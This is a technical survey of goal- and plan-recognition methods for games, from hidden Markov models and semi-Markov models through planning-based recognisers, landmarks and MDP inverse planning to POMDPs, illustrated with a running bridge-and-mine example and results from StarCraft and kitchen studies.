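Gold used an input-output HMM in a small action game in the style of The Legend of Zelda, partly to remind players returning after a long break what they had been trying to do. The hidden state was one of three goals: exploring for treasure, fighting monsters, or returning to town to bank the money. The observations were low-level movements and sword strokes, which are often ambiguous. A step east, for example, may bring the player closer to a monster, the town and unexplored land at once. Gold sorted the observations into nine categories, such as approaching the town with or without a monster in the same direction.

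The input was whether the player had just achieved a goal. Normally the model gave the player a 0.9 chance of keeping the current goal. When the player found a treasure chest, the model switched to a different transition matrix, with a 0.95 chance that the next goal was to return to town. Gold set these figures by hand. In an earlier study, also with hand-chosen probabilities, he had found that an HMM without this input did no better than a few simple rules.

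The emission probabilities came from counts of what players did under each of three instructions: kill 20 monsters, find a chest or return to the bank. Players then received the same three instructions again as a test. The baseline was a *finite state machine*, a set of rules of the kind game developers commonly use. It classified the player as exploring when they reached a new screen, fighting when they killed a monster, and returning when they moved closer to the bank.

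Nineteen players finished the test. Models trained on each player identified the goal 66 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the finite state machine and 33 per cent for chance. They were not significantly better than a model trained on Gold's own play, so personal training seemed to add little. Five players then repeated the experiment, and Gold trained new models on the second run alone. Accuracy for these players rose from 60 to 70 per cent. In a separate comparison, the new models scored 74 per cent and a model trained on a different player scored 63 per cent. Gold concludes that people need some experience before they develop a style that a model can learn. This is a problem for games, because the game can most easily dictate the player's goals during the tutorial, before the player has that experience.

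The result for experienced players comes from five people, two of whom had also practised in between. The players were following instructions, so the experiment did not test whether the model could detect a goal that a player had freely chosen or dropped.

### How long a phase lasts

A plain HMM assumes that the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the state has lasted. If that chance is 0.1 at every step, the chance of staying for exactly *d* steps is 0.9^(d−1) × 0.1. The average stay is ten steps, but the most likely length is one step, and longer stays become steadily less likely. This is a poor fit for goals such as killing twenty monsters, which cannot be completed in one step. Gold's model updated at least twice a second while the player was moving, so under the model a moving player would keep a goal for about five seconds on average.

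A *hidden semi-Markov model* gives each state a duration. *Bayesian Networks for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) defines it as a model in which the next state depends on both the current state and how long that state is due to last. A designer can then specify that a trip to the mine usually takes between five and fifteen minutes. In the bridge example, if players who set out for the mine rarely give up after two actions, a change of mind becomes less likely and the final probability moves back towards the fixed-goal figure of 0.52. The hidden state is larger than in an ordinary hidden Markov model, because the observer has to track the remaining time as well as the goal. Three goals with durations of up to 100 steps make 300 combinations.

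Researchers have mostly used the idea to track moving units. *Inferring Complex Agent Motions from Partial Trajectory Observations* (Southey, Loh and Wilkinson) combines it with a black-box path planner to infer, from a few sightings of a target, where the target is, where it started and where it is going. *A Semi-Markov Decision Model for Recognizing the Destination of a Maneuvering Agent* (Yin, Yue and colleagues) instead attaches the duration to each action. The destination is the hidden state, and another variable records whether the unit has completed its current action, so a slow unit halfway through a long move doesn't appear to choose a new direction at every tick of the game's clock.

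### Policies in levels

The models so far return a goal for each step, which is goal recognition, not plan recognition, by Mirsky and colleagues' definitions. In *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, Bui, Venkatesh and West (2011; first published in 2002) recover a plan by arranging policies in levels. A top-level policy chooses a policy on the level below and, when that one stops, chooses another. The lowest policies choose individual actions, and the observer sees a noisy record of the resulting states.

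The hierarchy of policies relaxes the Markov assumption where it does the most harm. Two people at the same spot in a corridor may walk in different directions because one is heading for the printer and the other for the exit. Under each policy, actions depend only on the current state, but the person's overall behaviour also depends on which intermediate policy is running, and the hierarchy includes that information.

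A policy can stop because it has succeeded or because it has failed. Bui and colleagues argue that most earlier recognisers did not use the current state of the world, and so could not distinguish a new plan that recovers from failure from one that is the next part of a larger plan. In the bridge example, the top-level policy could be "reach the port", with a policy below it for each road. The policy for the short road stops when the player comes within sight of the closed bridge, and the top-level policy then chooses the eastern road. If the player follows that road with probability 0.9, the probability of the mine ends at 0.38, as it did in the Bayesian network with a node for the closed bridge. This is close to the plain HMM's 0.37, but the explanation differs because the top-level policy cannot change in this model. A player heading for the port has therefore wanted to reach it all along,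 and the observer also learns which road the player has given up.

Exact inference becomes very slow as levels are added. Bui and colleagues therefore use a particle filter that samples only the state and the levels at which policies have just stopped. Once these are fixed, the exact probabilities of the policies are quick to compute. They first tested the method on a simulated building with eight rooms and four exits, where the sensor could mistake the walker's position for any neighbouring square. For the same accuracy, their filter needed about an eighth of the computing time of one that sampled everything.

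They then tracked real people with six cameras covering a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. When one person stopped beside a computer, "using the computer" and "passing through" were equally probable at first, but "using the computer" became more probable as the person stayed there. The estimated probability that this person would leave by the left-hand exit rose in the corridor. It stayed flat in the laboratory because the researchers had written only one policy for the whole laboratory, so movements inside it carried no information about the exit. The probability fell when the person turned right into an office, then approached 1 on the way out. For real people, they report only examples of individual walks and give no accuracy figure over many visitors.

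The model follows one top-level policy at a time, so it can't represent someone who alternates between two errands. A high-level policy also chooses the next policy from the current state alone. Bui and colleagues point out that the actor must therefore either see the whole state or ignore everything it saw earlier. A player who found the bridge shut yesterday would still be as likely as anyone else to try it today.

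### Learning build orders in StarCraft

Gold and Bui et al. both decided what the hidden states meant before they collected any data. The alternative is to fix only the number of states and find them with an algorithm, usually *Baum-Welch*, a form of expectation maximisation. It starts with arbitrary probabilities, uses smoothing to estimate which state the actor was in at each step, updates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

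Dereszynski, Hostetler and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Probabilistic Behavior Models in Real-Time Strategy Games*, learned an HMM in this way from 331 expert-level games of StarCraft. Each state specifies how likely the player is to produce each type of unit or building during a fixed interval, so a path through the states amounts to a build order. They wanted a model without preconceived strategic categories. The learned model can predict what a player will build next, simulate how a game might continue, or pick out games with unusual strategies.

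The 2011 model requires data on what the opponent has produced, which the fog of war normally hides. The same group's paper from a year later, *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games*, addresses this by adding a model of scouting. It still uses an HMM for the opponent's strategy, with 30 states and a step every 30 seconds. The scouting model accounts for how much of the opponent's main base and likely second base the scout has seen, so failing to find a building is good evidence that it isn't there only if the scout has searched most of that area. Synnaeve and Bessière's network, by contrast, used sightings of buildings only to rule out build trees that lacked them.

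The researchers tested the model on 509 games between two of StarCraft's three factions, covering roughly the first seven minutes. Their baseline predicted the average number of each unit at each point in the game. Once the scout had seen a unit, the baseline used the average over games that included that unit. The HMM predicted the two basic types of soldier better than this baseline from the start of scouting. It also did better on the buildings that unlock new technology, although the baseline sometimes caught up towards the end. The baseline was better at predicting workers during most of the opening, because nearly everyone builds workers as fast as possible.

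In one game, the model could have given the player about thirty seconds' notice of an attack. The opponent was preparing to fly a powerful unit called a Reaver behind the lines to kill workers, an attack that is devastating as a surprise but otherwise easy to stop. At the sixth step, the scout saw a building that could lead to a Reaver, but the model still gave a higher probability to a more conventional continuation. At the tenth, the scout saw a building whose only purpose is to allow Reavers, and the predicted probability of one rose sharply. The Reaver appeared at the eleventh. The researchers chose this game partly because the scouting was unusually good. Across all the games, scouts found that second building only 18 per cent of the time when it existed.

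### Telling players apart

In *Modeling Individual Differences in Game Behavior using HMM*, Bunian, Canossa and colleagues (2018; first published in 2017) used learned states to predict players' characteristics rather than their goals. Sixty-six people played a role-playing game for an hour in a laboratory and answered questionnaires about their personality and gaming experience. The analysis covered the first level, a small house with three characters and up to three quests, and sorted behaviour into 13 kinds of action.

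Bunian and colleagues trained HMMs of several sizes and kept the one with five states, which gave the best balance between fit and number of parameters. They named the states after the actions that dominated them: exploring, engaging with characters, socialising, achieving and aggression. They then used the Viterbi algorithm to label every action with a state. The labels depend on context, so one player's looting straight after a quest fight was labelled as achieving, although looting is otherwise typical of exploring.

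A standard classifier used the number of times each player was in each state to predict whether the player was above or below average on each trait. The baseline was the same classifier with simple counts of the 13 actions. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Trait | HMM states | Action counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming expertise | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 59.1 | 60.1 |
| Neuroticism | 57.9 | 46.8 |
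| Agreeableness | 57.7 | 42.1 |
| Extraversion | 57.6 | 55.1 |
| Openness | 54.1 | 57.9 |

Only the expertise result is convincing, and even there the gap is about six players. Experts spent more time achieving, and novices more time in conversation. The HMM predicted personality correctly 54 to 59 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. Two of the baseline's scores are below 50 per cent, which suggests how much chance alone can move these figures with 66 players. The extraversion findings are also hard to use, because the paper describes extraverts as less aggressive than introverts in one place and more aggressive in another.

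Some of the HMM's improvement over the baseline may come from grouping similar actions. Bunian and colleagues present the comparison as a test of sequences against totals, but counting the HMM's states discards their order. The classifier also has less room to overfit with the HMM's five counts than with the baseline's thirteen.

### Where hidden Markov models fail

Baum-Welch searches for states that make the recorded actions probable, but these states need not be goals. Gold warns that they may mean something entirely different. In speech recognition, he notes, textbooks treat the hidden states as speech sounds, but training can produce states that nobody can interpret. Bunian and colleagues interpreted a state full of unprovoked attacks in their model as "aggression", but a player in that state might be angry, bored or testing what the game allows.

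The data may not determine the number of states. In the 2012 StarCraft study, models with 25, 30 and 35 states predicted unseen games equally well, and the researchers chose 30 by inspecting the results and using their knowledge of the game. People can at least inspect an HMM. Recurrent neural networks have taken over much of this work, but Educative's *Summary* of methods for game data recommends them only where there is plenty of data and accuracy matters more than interpretability.

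An HMM's hidden state also retains little information about the past. With two goals and a 0.1 chance of switching, each step moves the probability a fifth of the way to 0.5. If the player buys a rope and then does ten things that are equally likely under both goals, the probability of the mine falls from 0.75 to 0.53, although the player still has the rope. In the StarCraft study, the hidden state did not record elapsed time. The first few minutes of most games look alike, so the model used a single state for them and often left it too soon, predicting soldiers before anyone could have built one. The simple averages avoided this error because they depended on elapsed time.

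A designer can extend a hidden Markov model's memory by splitting states, for example into "wants the port and has seen the closed bridge" and "wants the port and has not". But each added fact doubles the number of states, so this soon becomes as demanding as adding beliefs to Pynadath and Wellman's traffic model.

An HMM also doesn't represent why an action serves a goal. Bui and colleagues deliberately left rewards out of their model so that it could track people whether or not they behaved optimally. As a result, an emission probability only records what actors with a certain goal tend to do. If the game's designers moved the port to the west coast, the table would still give port-bound players a probability of one half of walking east. Gold's categories are more robust, because "approaching the town" keeps its meaning wherever the town is. But his program counts a move as an approach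 only if it points at least partly towards the town, so a player who has to walk away from the town to get round a wall appears to be going somewhere else.

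## Recognition by planning

For each candidate goal, a recogniser that plans works out what a sensible actor would do and compares this with what the player did. It stores no plans and, unlike a hidden Markov model, needs no table of what players heading for the port usually do. If the port moves, it needs only the new map. However, it needs an accurate model of the world, and it assumes that the actor tries to keep action costs low.

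### Plans made on demand

A *domain model* replaces the plan library. It lists the facts that can be true of the world and describes each action by its cost, the facts it requires and the facts it changes. For example, walking north from the town requires the player to be in the town and leaves the player one step north of it. A general-purpose planning program can combine these actions into a plan for any goal from any starting point, so nobody has to write separate plans for every position on the map.

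In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used planners to recognise goals. They keep a candidate goal if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for it contains all the observed actions in order. To test this, they turn the observations into extra goals. They add a copy of each observed action to the domain model. The copy also records that the observation has been accounted for, and the planner can use it only after using the copies for all earlier observations. The planner then solves the problem with and without the extra goals. If the minimum cost is the same, the candidate goal is kept.

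In one of their examples, an actor with six lettered blocks could be spelling "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the actor take T off A, take R off E and later pick up T. Each word needs at least 14 actions. Only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 actions by a plan that includes the three observed ones, so the recogniser rules out the other two words.

A designer who has a plan library can convert it into a domain model. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016, written in 2009) extended the conversion to libraries with loops. The reverse is not generally possible, because a library doesn't contain enough information about how plans interact. For example, a library with one plan for visiting the mine and another for visiting the port doesn't show whether a player can combine them into one trip. A planner can work this out if the observer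 gives it both destinations as a single goal.

Finding optimal plans is slow. With about 20 candidate words, the exact method took 20 minutes or more per problem. Ramírez and Geffner also tried a faster planner that doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, which took 8 to 24 seconds, and a heuristic that took less than half a second. The heuristic builds a rough plan as if actions never undid anything, then counts how many observations the plan includes. On a navigation task, it returned the same goals as the exact method once the observer had seen 30 per cent of the actions. On the word task, the two lists of goals overlapped by 74 to 94 per cent.

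The 2009 method only accepts or rejects goals. In the bridge example, it would accept only the mine after the player took two steps north. Once the player turned back, it would reject both goals, because no optimal plan for either goal includes walking north and returning.

### From costs to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner replaced this filter with probabilities in 2010. For each goal *G*, their recogniser asks the planner for the cost of the best plan that fits the observations *O* and the cost of the best plan that doesn't. The difference determines the likelihood:

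Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O))).

The likelihood is close to 1 when fitting the observations makes the actor's plan cost much less, so that Δ is strongly negative, and close to 0 when it makes the plan cost much more. As with the noisily rational actor, β determines how strongly a difference in cost affects the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with the priors.

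Comparing the fitting plan with the optimal plan overall can miss useful evidence. Suppose an actor on a grid can't move diagonally, and its first move is up. One goal is directly above it, and two others are above it to the left and right. The move is part of a shortest route to all three, so the comparison with the optimal plan gives zero for each. But an actor heading for either side goal could have started sideways without lengthening its route, while one heading straight up would have needed extra steps. Ramírez and Geffner's difference therefore favours the goal directly above.

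In one example, an actor wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. Its path isn't a shortest route to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. The 2010 method instead gives each destination a probability. It favours three during the first few steps, then two as the actor turns, and finally the one where the actor ends up.

The formula considers only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one fits the observations, the likelihood is 0.5, although an actor choosing at random among the four would follow that plan a quarter of the time. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works best when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones. It is less suitable for open ground with many equally short routes.

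### The bridge example with a planner

For the bridge example, suppose the mine is four steps north of the town, or eight by another path, and the port is eight steps away by the eastern road. The observer knows that the bridge is shut. Leaving out the rope and setting β to 1, these are the costs of the best plans with and without the observed steps:

| Observed so far | Mine: with / without | Port: with / without | Probability of the mine |
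|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps north | 4 / 8 | 12 / 8 | 0.98 |
| One step back | 6 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 0.87 |
| Two steps back | 8 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 0.50 |
| One step east | 10 / 4 | 12 / 8 | 0.12 |

The 12 steps to the port are two north, two back and eight along the road. After the walk north, the difference is −4 for the mine and 4 for the port, which gives likelihoods of 0.982 and 0.018. The planner almost excludes the port because it assumes that the player also knows the bridge is shut. A companion that acted on this result would walk to the mine and still be there when the player returned to town.

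The port's final probability is 0.88, but the reason is doubtful. The recogniser can't represent a player discovering that the bridge is shut. The port scores higher because a port-bound player would have wasted four steps and a mine-bound player six. Both likelihoods are very low, 0.018 for the port and 0.002 for the mine, which suggests that neither explanation is good, but dividing by their sum hides this. With β at 0.1, the mine's probability would have reached only 0.60 after the walk north, and the port's would have finished at 0.53. Representing the discovery requires a model of what the player believes, which a POMDP provides.

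### Landmarks as a shortcut

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method solves two planning problems for every candidate goal. When the goals were 20 candidate words, an optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per recognition problem. LAMA, a faster planner, did equally well with a limit of four minutes, except when only a tenth of the actions had been observed. When LAMA stopped at the first plan it found, each problem took less than a minute, but the true word was among the most likely only 73 per cent of the time, even with every action observed. Stopping at the first plan caused no errors in recognising attacks on computer servers, so its effect on accuracy depends heavily on the task.

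An online observer has to repeat much of this work after each new action. It can avoid most of that work by using *landmarks*, the facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) uses landmarks to eliminate goals before running a planner, and *Landmark-Based Heuristics for Goal Recognition* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2017) uses them to score goals without one.

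To check whether a fact is a landmark, the program removes every action that could make it true, then tests whether the goal can still be reached in a simplified world where actions never undo anything. If the goal can't be reached, the fact is a landmark. The test is fast, and the program has to find the landmarks only once. It may miss some, because finding all of them can be as hard as planning.

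*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) gives an example in which an actor is stacking blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The actor lifts block E off A and puts it on D. Including landmarks that were already true at the start, the observer can now count six of the ten landmarks for RED, five of ten for BED and five of eleven for SAD, so RED leads with 60 per cent. If the observer sees a late landmark without the earlier ones it depends on, the program counts the earlier ones too, which helps when observations are missing.

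One of their two scores is close to this simple percentage, but averages it over the separate parts of a goal. The other gives a landmark less weight if several goals share it. With this weighting, RED scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. Neither score is a probability. The recogniser returns the goal with the highest score and, if the designer chooses, any others within a set margin.

The margin has a large effect on the results. On problems with blocks and about 20 candidate goals, Pereira and colleagues compared the averaged score with Ramírez and Geffner's fast heuristic from 2009. The table gives the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those returned, with the average number of goals returned in brackets:

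| Actions observed | Landmarks, top score only | Landmarks, 20-point margin | 2009 heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.9 (1.1) | 86.4 (8.9) | 86.8 (7.8) |
| 50% | 65.1 (1.1) | 98.7 (6.1) | 97.9 (2.6) |
| 100% | 100 (1.1) | 100 (2.5) | 100 (1.5) |

Pereira and colleagues describe their scores as more accurate than earlier methods, but in this domain the wide margin is accurate partly because it returns longer lists. A companion that must choose one place to go gains little from a list of six. The gain in speed is clearer. Over 15 domains, landmark recognition never took more than a second, while the 2009 heuristic took up to 25 seconds and the 2010 method up to the 20-minute limit.

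Landmark counting also does poorly on the bridge example. If the two paths to the mine meet only at their ends, the town and the mine are the only places that every plan for the mine includes, so they are its only landmarks. The only open route to the port is the eastern road, so all nine places along it are landmarks, including the town and the port. Because the player starts in town, the mine has one landmark out of two and the port one out of nine before the first move. Walking north and back changes neither score. The port overtakes the mine only at the fourth step east, when it reaches five out of nine. The method is better suited to tasks like assembling or delivering things, where a goal has many necessary stages.

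*Online Goal Recognition as Reasoning over Landmarks* combines the two approaches by using landmarks to reduce the number of goals for which an online observer has to plan. In *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024) estimate plan costs without searching for plans. Their linear program calculates how many times a plan would have to use each action, ignoring the order. It minimises the total cost under constraints that require the observed actions to appear. They prove that the resulting estimate never exceeds the true cost of a plan that fits the observations. The estimate can be too low, because the cheapest set of actions may not work in any order.

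### Observations that may be wrong

The methods so far try to fit every observation, which is a mistake if some observations are false. Sohrabi and colleagues let the planner discard an observation at a penalty. Their observations can also be facts instead of actions. For example, a game could report that the player is near the bridge without identifying the action that got them there.

The size of the penalty for discarding an observation can change which plan the planner chooses. In the bridge example, a port-bound plan that includes the walk north and back costs 12. A plan that goes straight along the road costs 8, plus the penalty for discarding four observations. If the penalty per observation is less than the cost of one step, the planner treats the whole northern trip as a sensor error, and the observer loses its best evidence that the player found the bridge shut.

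Sohrabi and colleagues also use the planner to generate many plans per goal and add up their probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on one best plan. The patent document *Plan recognition with unreliable observations* explains why this helps with goals that people pursue in more than one way. A person may have a salad for dinner, or a salad and a sandwich. If the recogniser uses only the shortest plan, observing the sandwich makes "dinner" improbable or even impossible. The planner can search for plans that differ as much as possible or for plans of the highest quality. Sohrabi and colleagues found that high-quality plans were better for plan recognition in most domains.

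Generating so many plans takes a lot of computation. When Pereira and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 plans, it timed out on every problem in 14 of their 15 domains. The original code was unavailable, so they wrote their own version, though they used a planner and advice from Sohrabi. Many of their problems were also larger than those in earlier tests.

### Inverse planning in a Markov decision process

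The planners above assume that every action has a predictable effect. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) allows for chance, such as a current that sometimes pushes a boat off course. The actor knows what state it is in but not exactly where each action will lead, so it compares expected costs. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker and colleagues assumed a noisily rational actor in an MDP and used Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its moves.

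The observer first calculates the expected cost of every action in every state for each goal. The noisy-rationality formula turns these costs into action probabilities, and the likelihood of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In the bridge example, a step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the journey because the player has to undo it. With β = 1, a player on the northern path walks towards the goal with probability 0.88 and away from it with probability 0.12. If the player can leave the town by three paths (north, east or the longer way to the mine), the probability that the mine is the goal reaches 0.98 after two steps north, and the probability that the port is the goal is 0.88 after the step east. The cost-difference method gave the same two probabilities, and both methods assume that the player knows about the bridge.

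Once the observer has calculated the costs, each update only requires looking up a few numbers, which makes the method attractive for small game maps. But as Ramírez and Geffner point out, it has to calculate and store a value for every combination of state, action and goal, and Baker and colleagues' version needs an unbroken record of the actor's moves. A classical planner searches only the states it needs and can fill in missing actions.

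To explain how people infer goals, Baker and colleagues compared their models with people's ratings of the goals of the animated figures in mazes. In one model the figure had a single fixed goal, in another its goal could change, and in a third it could visit an intermediate place before its final destination. The model with changing goals matched people's ratings best, both when people judged the current goal and when they looked back at an earlier one, with correlations above 0.9. A simple rule based only on the figure's latest movement did worse. When people instead had to predict a figure's future path from its earlier ones, the model with intermediate places did best.

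People's inferences therefore resemble inverse planning, at least for simple figures in mazes that both the figure and the observer can see completely. This suggests that a companion using inverse planning would often reach the same conclusion as a human teammate, and make some of the same errors. The match doesn't show that the inferences are correct, because the figures had no real goals.

### A helper in a cooperative game

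Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) used MDP recognition to control a helper in a game where two characters chase ghosts through a maze. Their system, CAPIR (Collaborative Action Planning with Intention Recognition), keeps the calculation manageable by treating each ghost as a separate subtask with its own MDP. On a map with 100 squares, two players and three ghosts have 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations of positions. Two players and one ghost have only a million, so three separate MDPs need about three million.

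CAPIR infers from the human player's moves which ghost the player is chasing, treating each ghost as a separate subtask. It then weights the value of each possible helper action for each subtask by that subtask's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. If the player is probably chasing the ghost on the left, the helper moves to cut off that ghost's escape, unless another move would be nearly as good for catching that ghost and much better for catching the others.

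Nguyen and colleagues compared the helper with human partners and found that its performance was close to theirs. This comparison is more useful to a game designer than recognition accuracy alone, because a helper can sometimes do well without knowing the player's exact goal. However, the game suited the method because it divided neatly into subtasks and both partners could see the map. Splitting the game this way also ignores how the subtasks affect each other, for instance when chasing one ghost drives another into a better hiding place.

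### Joining plan hierarchies to planning

Planners usually search through individual actions, whereas plan libraries also contain the larger tasks those actions belong to. In a *hierarchical task network* (HTN), methods divide a task such as making soup into smaller tasks, as the rules of a plan library do, and basic actions have preconditions and effects, as in a domain model. An HTN planner can therefore reject a plan that follows the hierarchy but would fail because, say, the onion is already in the pan.

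A recogniser from 2018 applied Ramírez and Geffner's idea to these networks by making the HTN planner include the observed actions. It returned the goal with the lowest-cost plan that fitted the observations, without a probability. This can favour the wrong goal. Suppose one goal has two plans, one costing 4 that doesn't fit the observations and one costing 6 that does. A second goal has only one plan, which costs 7 and also fits. The recogniser picks the first goal because 6 is less than 7. But an actor with that goal would probably have used the plan costing 4, while an actor with the second goal would have had to use the plan costing 7.

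*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) corrects this by modelling how a goal produces observations in three stages. The actor first chooses methods to break the goal down into actions, with lower-cost methods more probable. It then orders the actions by repeatedly picking one that is currently possible, much as an actor in PHATT picks from its pending set. Finally, the actor carries out an unknown part of the plan, and the observer sees some or all of that part. To estimate the likelihood, the program divides the probability of a plan that fits the observations by that of a plan found without them. It uses the planner's lowest-cost plans, which aren't always the most probable.

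Running the planner twice for every goal would take too long with a large set of goals, so the program first finds up to five goals that can explain the observations and compares only those. The main test used a kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which make more than 1,000 possible meals. When the observer saw every action up to a given point in the plan, the percentages of correct answers were:

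| Part of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 recogniser, its only answer | 6.0 | 32.6 | 80.9 | 91.5 |
| 2026 framework, top answer | 10.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| 2026 framework, top three | 19.8 | 71.8 | 97.4 | 96.3 |

The framework's top answer was more accurate than the older recogniser's early in the plan and less accurate later. Its largest gains come from comparing three guesses with one, which is fair only if the application can use all three. A kitchen assistant, for example, might fetch an ingredient that all three likely meals need. When the researchers removed a fifth of the observed actions, the top answer had almost no advantage even early on, and 80 per cent of the way through the plan it was correct 66 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the older recogniser. The test plans came from planners that minimise cost, which favours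 a recogniser that does the same. The framework took 23.9 seconds per problem on average, compared with 5.1 for the older recogniser.

On Monroe, a standard set of plan recognition problems, the framework also did better early in the plan. After seeing a tenth of the plan, it had the correct goal among its top three in 65 per cent of cases, while the older recogniser's single answer was correct in 30 per cent. Both were always correct after seeing 30 per cent of the plan. The researchers left out problems that took the older recogniser more than 500 seconds, so these results don't cover the hardest cases.

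Actions that don't belong to the goal remain a practical difficulty. In one kitchen test, researchers took a plan for making spaghetti carbonara and inserted a single action that added milk to another pan. The 2018 recogniser inferred that the actor was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted an action that put spaghetti in a third pan, it found no explanation. In theory, the new framework keeps carbonara as a possibility in both cases, but it needs an HTN planner that can insert actions from outside the hierarchy. The researchers had no such planner, so they tested only the older recogniser on these examples. For now, if an HTN's only method for reaching the port is to walk along the eastern road, the recogniser will rule out the port after the player's two steps north.

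## POMDPs: agents that act on incomplete or false beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) separates the state of the world from what the actor believes about it. In the bridge example, a player heading for the port may believe that the bridge is probably open, which would make walking north sensible.

### Acting on a belief

Like an MDP, a POMDP has states, actions, a cost for each action, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. It adds a set of *percepts*, the things the actor might see or hear, and the probability of each percept in each state. Most papers call these "observations", which is easy to confuse with the observer's record of the actor. The actor never learns the state directly. It keeps a *belief state* b, which gives every possible state a probability, and updates it after taking action *a* and receiving percept *z*:

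b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

This is the forward recursion of a hidden Markov model with actions added, but here the actor does the calculation. Suppose the player is 80 per cent sure that the bridge is open and then sees it through fog. In fog, a shut bridge looks shut nine times out of ten, and an open one looks shut two times out of ten. If the bridge looks shut, the player's belief that it is open falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.18), or 0.47, whereas on a clear day it would fall to zero.

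A *policy* for a POMDP assigns an action to every belief state. In the planning example, the port is eight steps away by the eastern road. Suppose the route over the bridge takes six steps, and a player who walks two steps north, finds the bridge shut and goes round walks twelve in total. If the player believes that the bridge is open with probability p, setting off north takes 6p + 12(1 − p) steps on average, which is less than eight when p is above two-thirds. The best policy is therefore to try the bridge when p is above two-thirds and take the road when p is below it. The planner computes this policy from the map and from what the player can see.

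Researchers use POMDPs in two ways, and the titles of their papers seldom show which. Some model the actor as a POMDP agent with incomplete information about the world, and infer its goal from what it does. Others model the observer as the POMDP agent. The actor's goal is then the hidden part of the state, and the observer plans where to stand, when to look and when to help. The actor in these models may know everything about its surroundings, but explaining the walk towards the closed bridge requires a model of the actor's own uncertainty.

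### Solving a POMDP for every goal

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), extended their planning-based recogniser to actors with incomplete information. The actor and the observer share one POMDP, including the actor's initial belief, and only the goal is hidden. For each candidate goal *G*, a planner estimates V(b, G), the expected cost of reaching the goal from belief state b. The expected cost of starting with action *a* is then

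Q(a, b, G) = c(a, b) + Σ_z P(z | a, b) × V(b′, G),

where c(a, b) is the immediate cost and b′ is the belief state after the action and the percept. The noisy-rationality formula turns these costs into probabilities for the actor's next action. (The paper prints that formula without its minus sign, but Q is a cost, so dearer actions have to be less likely.)

An observer that sees every action and everything the actor sees can track the actor's belief step by step and multiply the probabilities of the actions. Observers rarely see that much, so Ramírez and Geffner simulate thousands of actors for each goal, each with its own percepts. They use the share whose actions include the observed ones in the right order as the likelihood of the observations given that goal.

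In their main example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and drawer 2 with probability 0.4. B is most likely to be in drawer 2 and has only a 0.1 chance of being in drawer 1. When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item one time in five. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. This is a sensible search for someone who wants A. After he fails to find A in drawer 1, his belief that it is there drops from 0.6 to 0.23, so he tries drawer 2. After he fails there too, it rises back to 0.6, so he tries drawer 1 again. From priors of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for both, the recogniser computes probabilities of 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. The probability of B falls only a little because the observer may have missed other actions, and a longer search for B could include the three that were seen.

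Ramírez and Geffner also tested an office, where the actor wants coffee, a printed article or both and may find the printer clogged or out of paper, and a kitchen, where the actor searches cupboards for the ingredients of one of five dishes. The last three columns give the percentage of problems in which the true goal came out as most likely, by the share of actions observed:

| Test | States | Time to solve for all goals | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen |
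|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2,304 | 3.4 seconds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Drawers | 3,072 | 4.5 seconds | 77 | 80 | 93 |
| Kitchen | 69,120 | 10.1 seconds | 73 | 85 | 95 |

The recogniser used the same planner that generated the test behaviour, and it knew the actor's initial belief. The figures therefore measure how much missing actions worsen recognition when the observer's model of the actor is correct. Ramírez and Geffner left the case where the two models differ for future work, but they described a partial remedy, in which the observer lists several possible initial beliefs, gives each a prior, and infers the belief and the goal together.

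### The bridge example with a player who may be wrong

The bridge example needs that remedy because the observer doesn't know what the player thinks about the bridge. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to the player thinking the bridge is open and 0.3 to the player thinking it is shut. A port-bound player walks north with probability 0.9 if they think it is open and 0.1 if they think it is shut, so the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A port-bound player who sees that the bridge is shut turns east with probability 0.9. These are round numbers, but a planner would give similar ones. With β at 1 and the distances above, a player certain that the bridge is open walks north with probability 0.88, and one certain that it is shut does so with probability 0.02.

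The figures for a mine-bound player stay as they were, so the probabilities run as follows:

| After observing | Mine | Port, thought the bridge open | Port, thought it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| North | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| East | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

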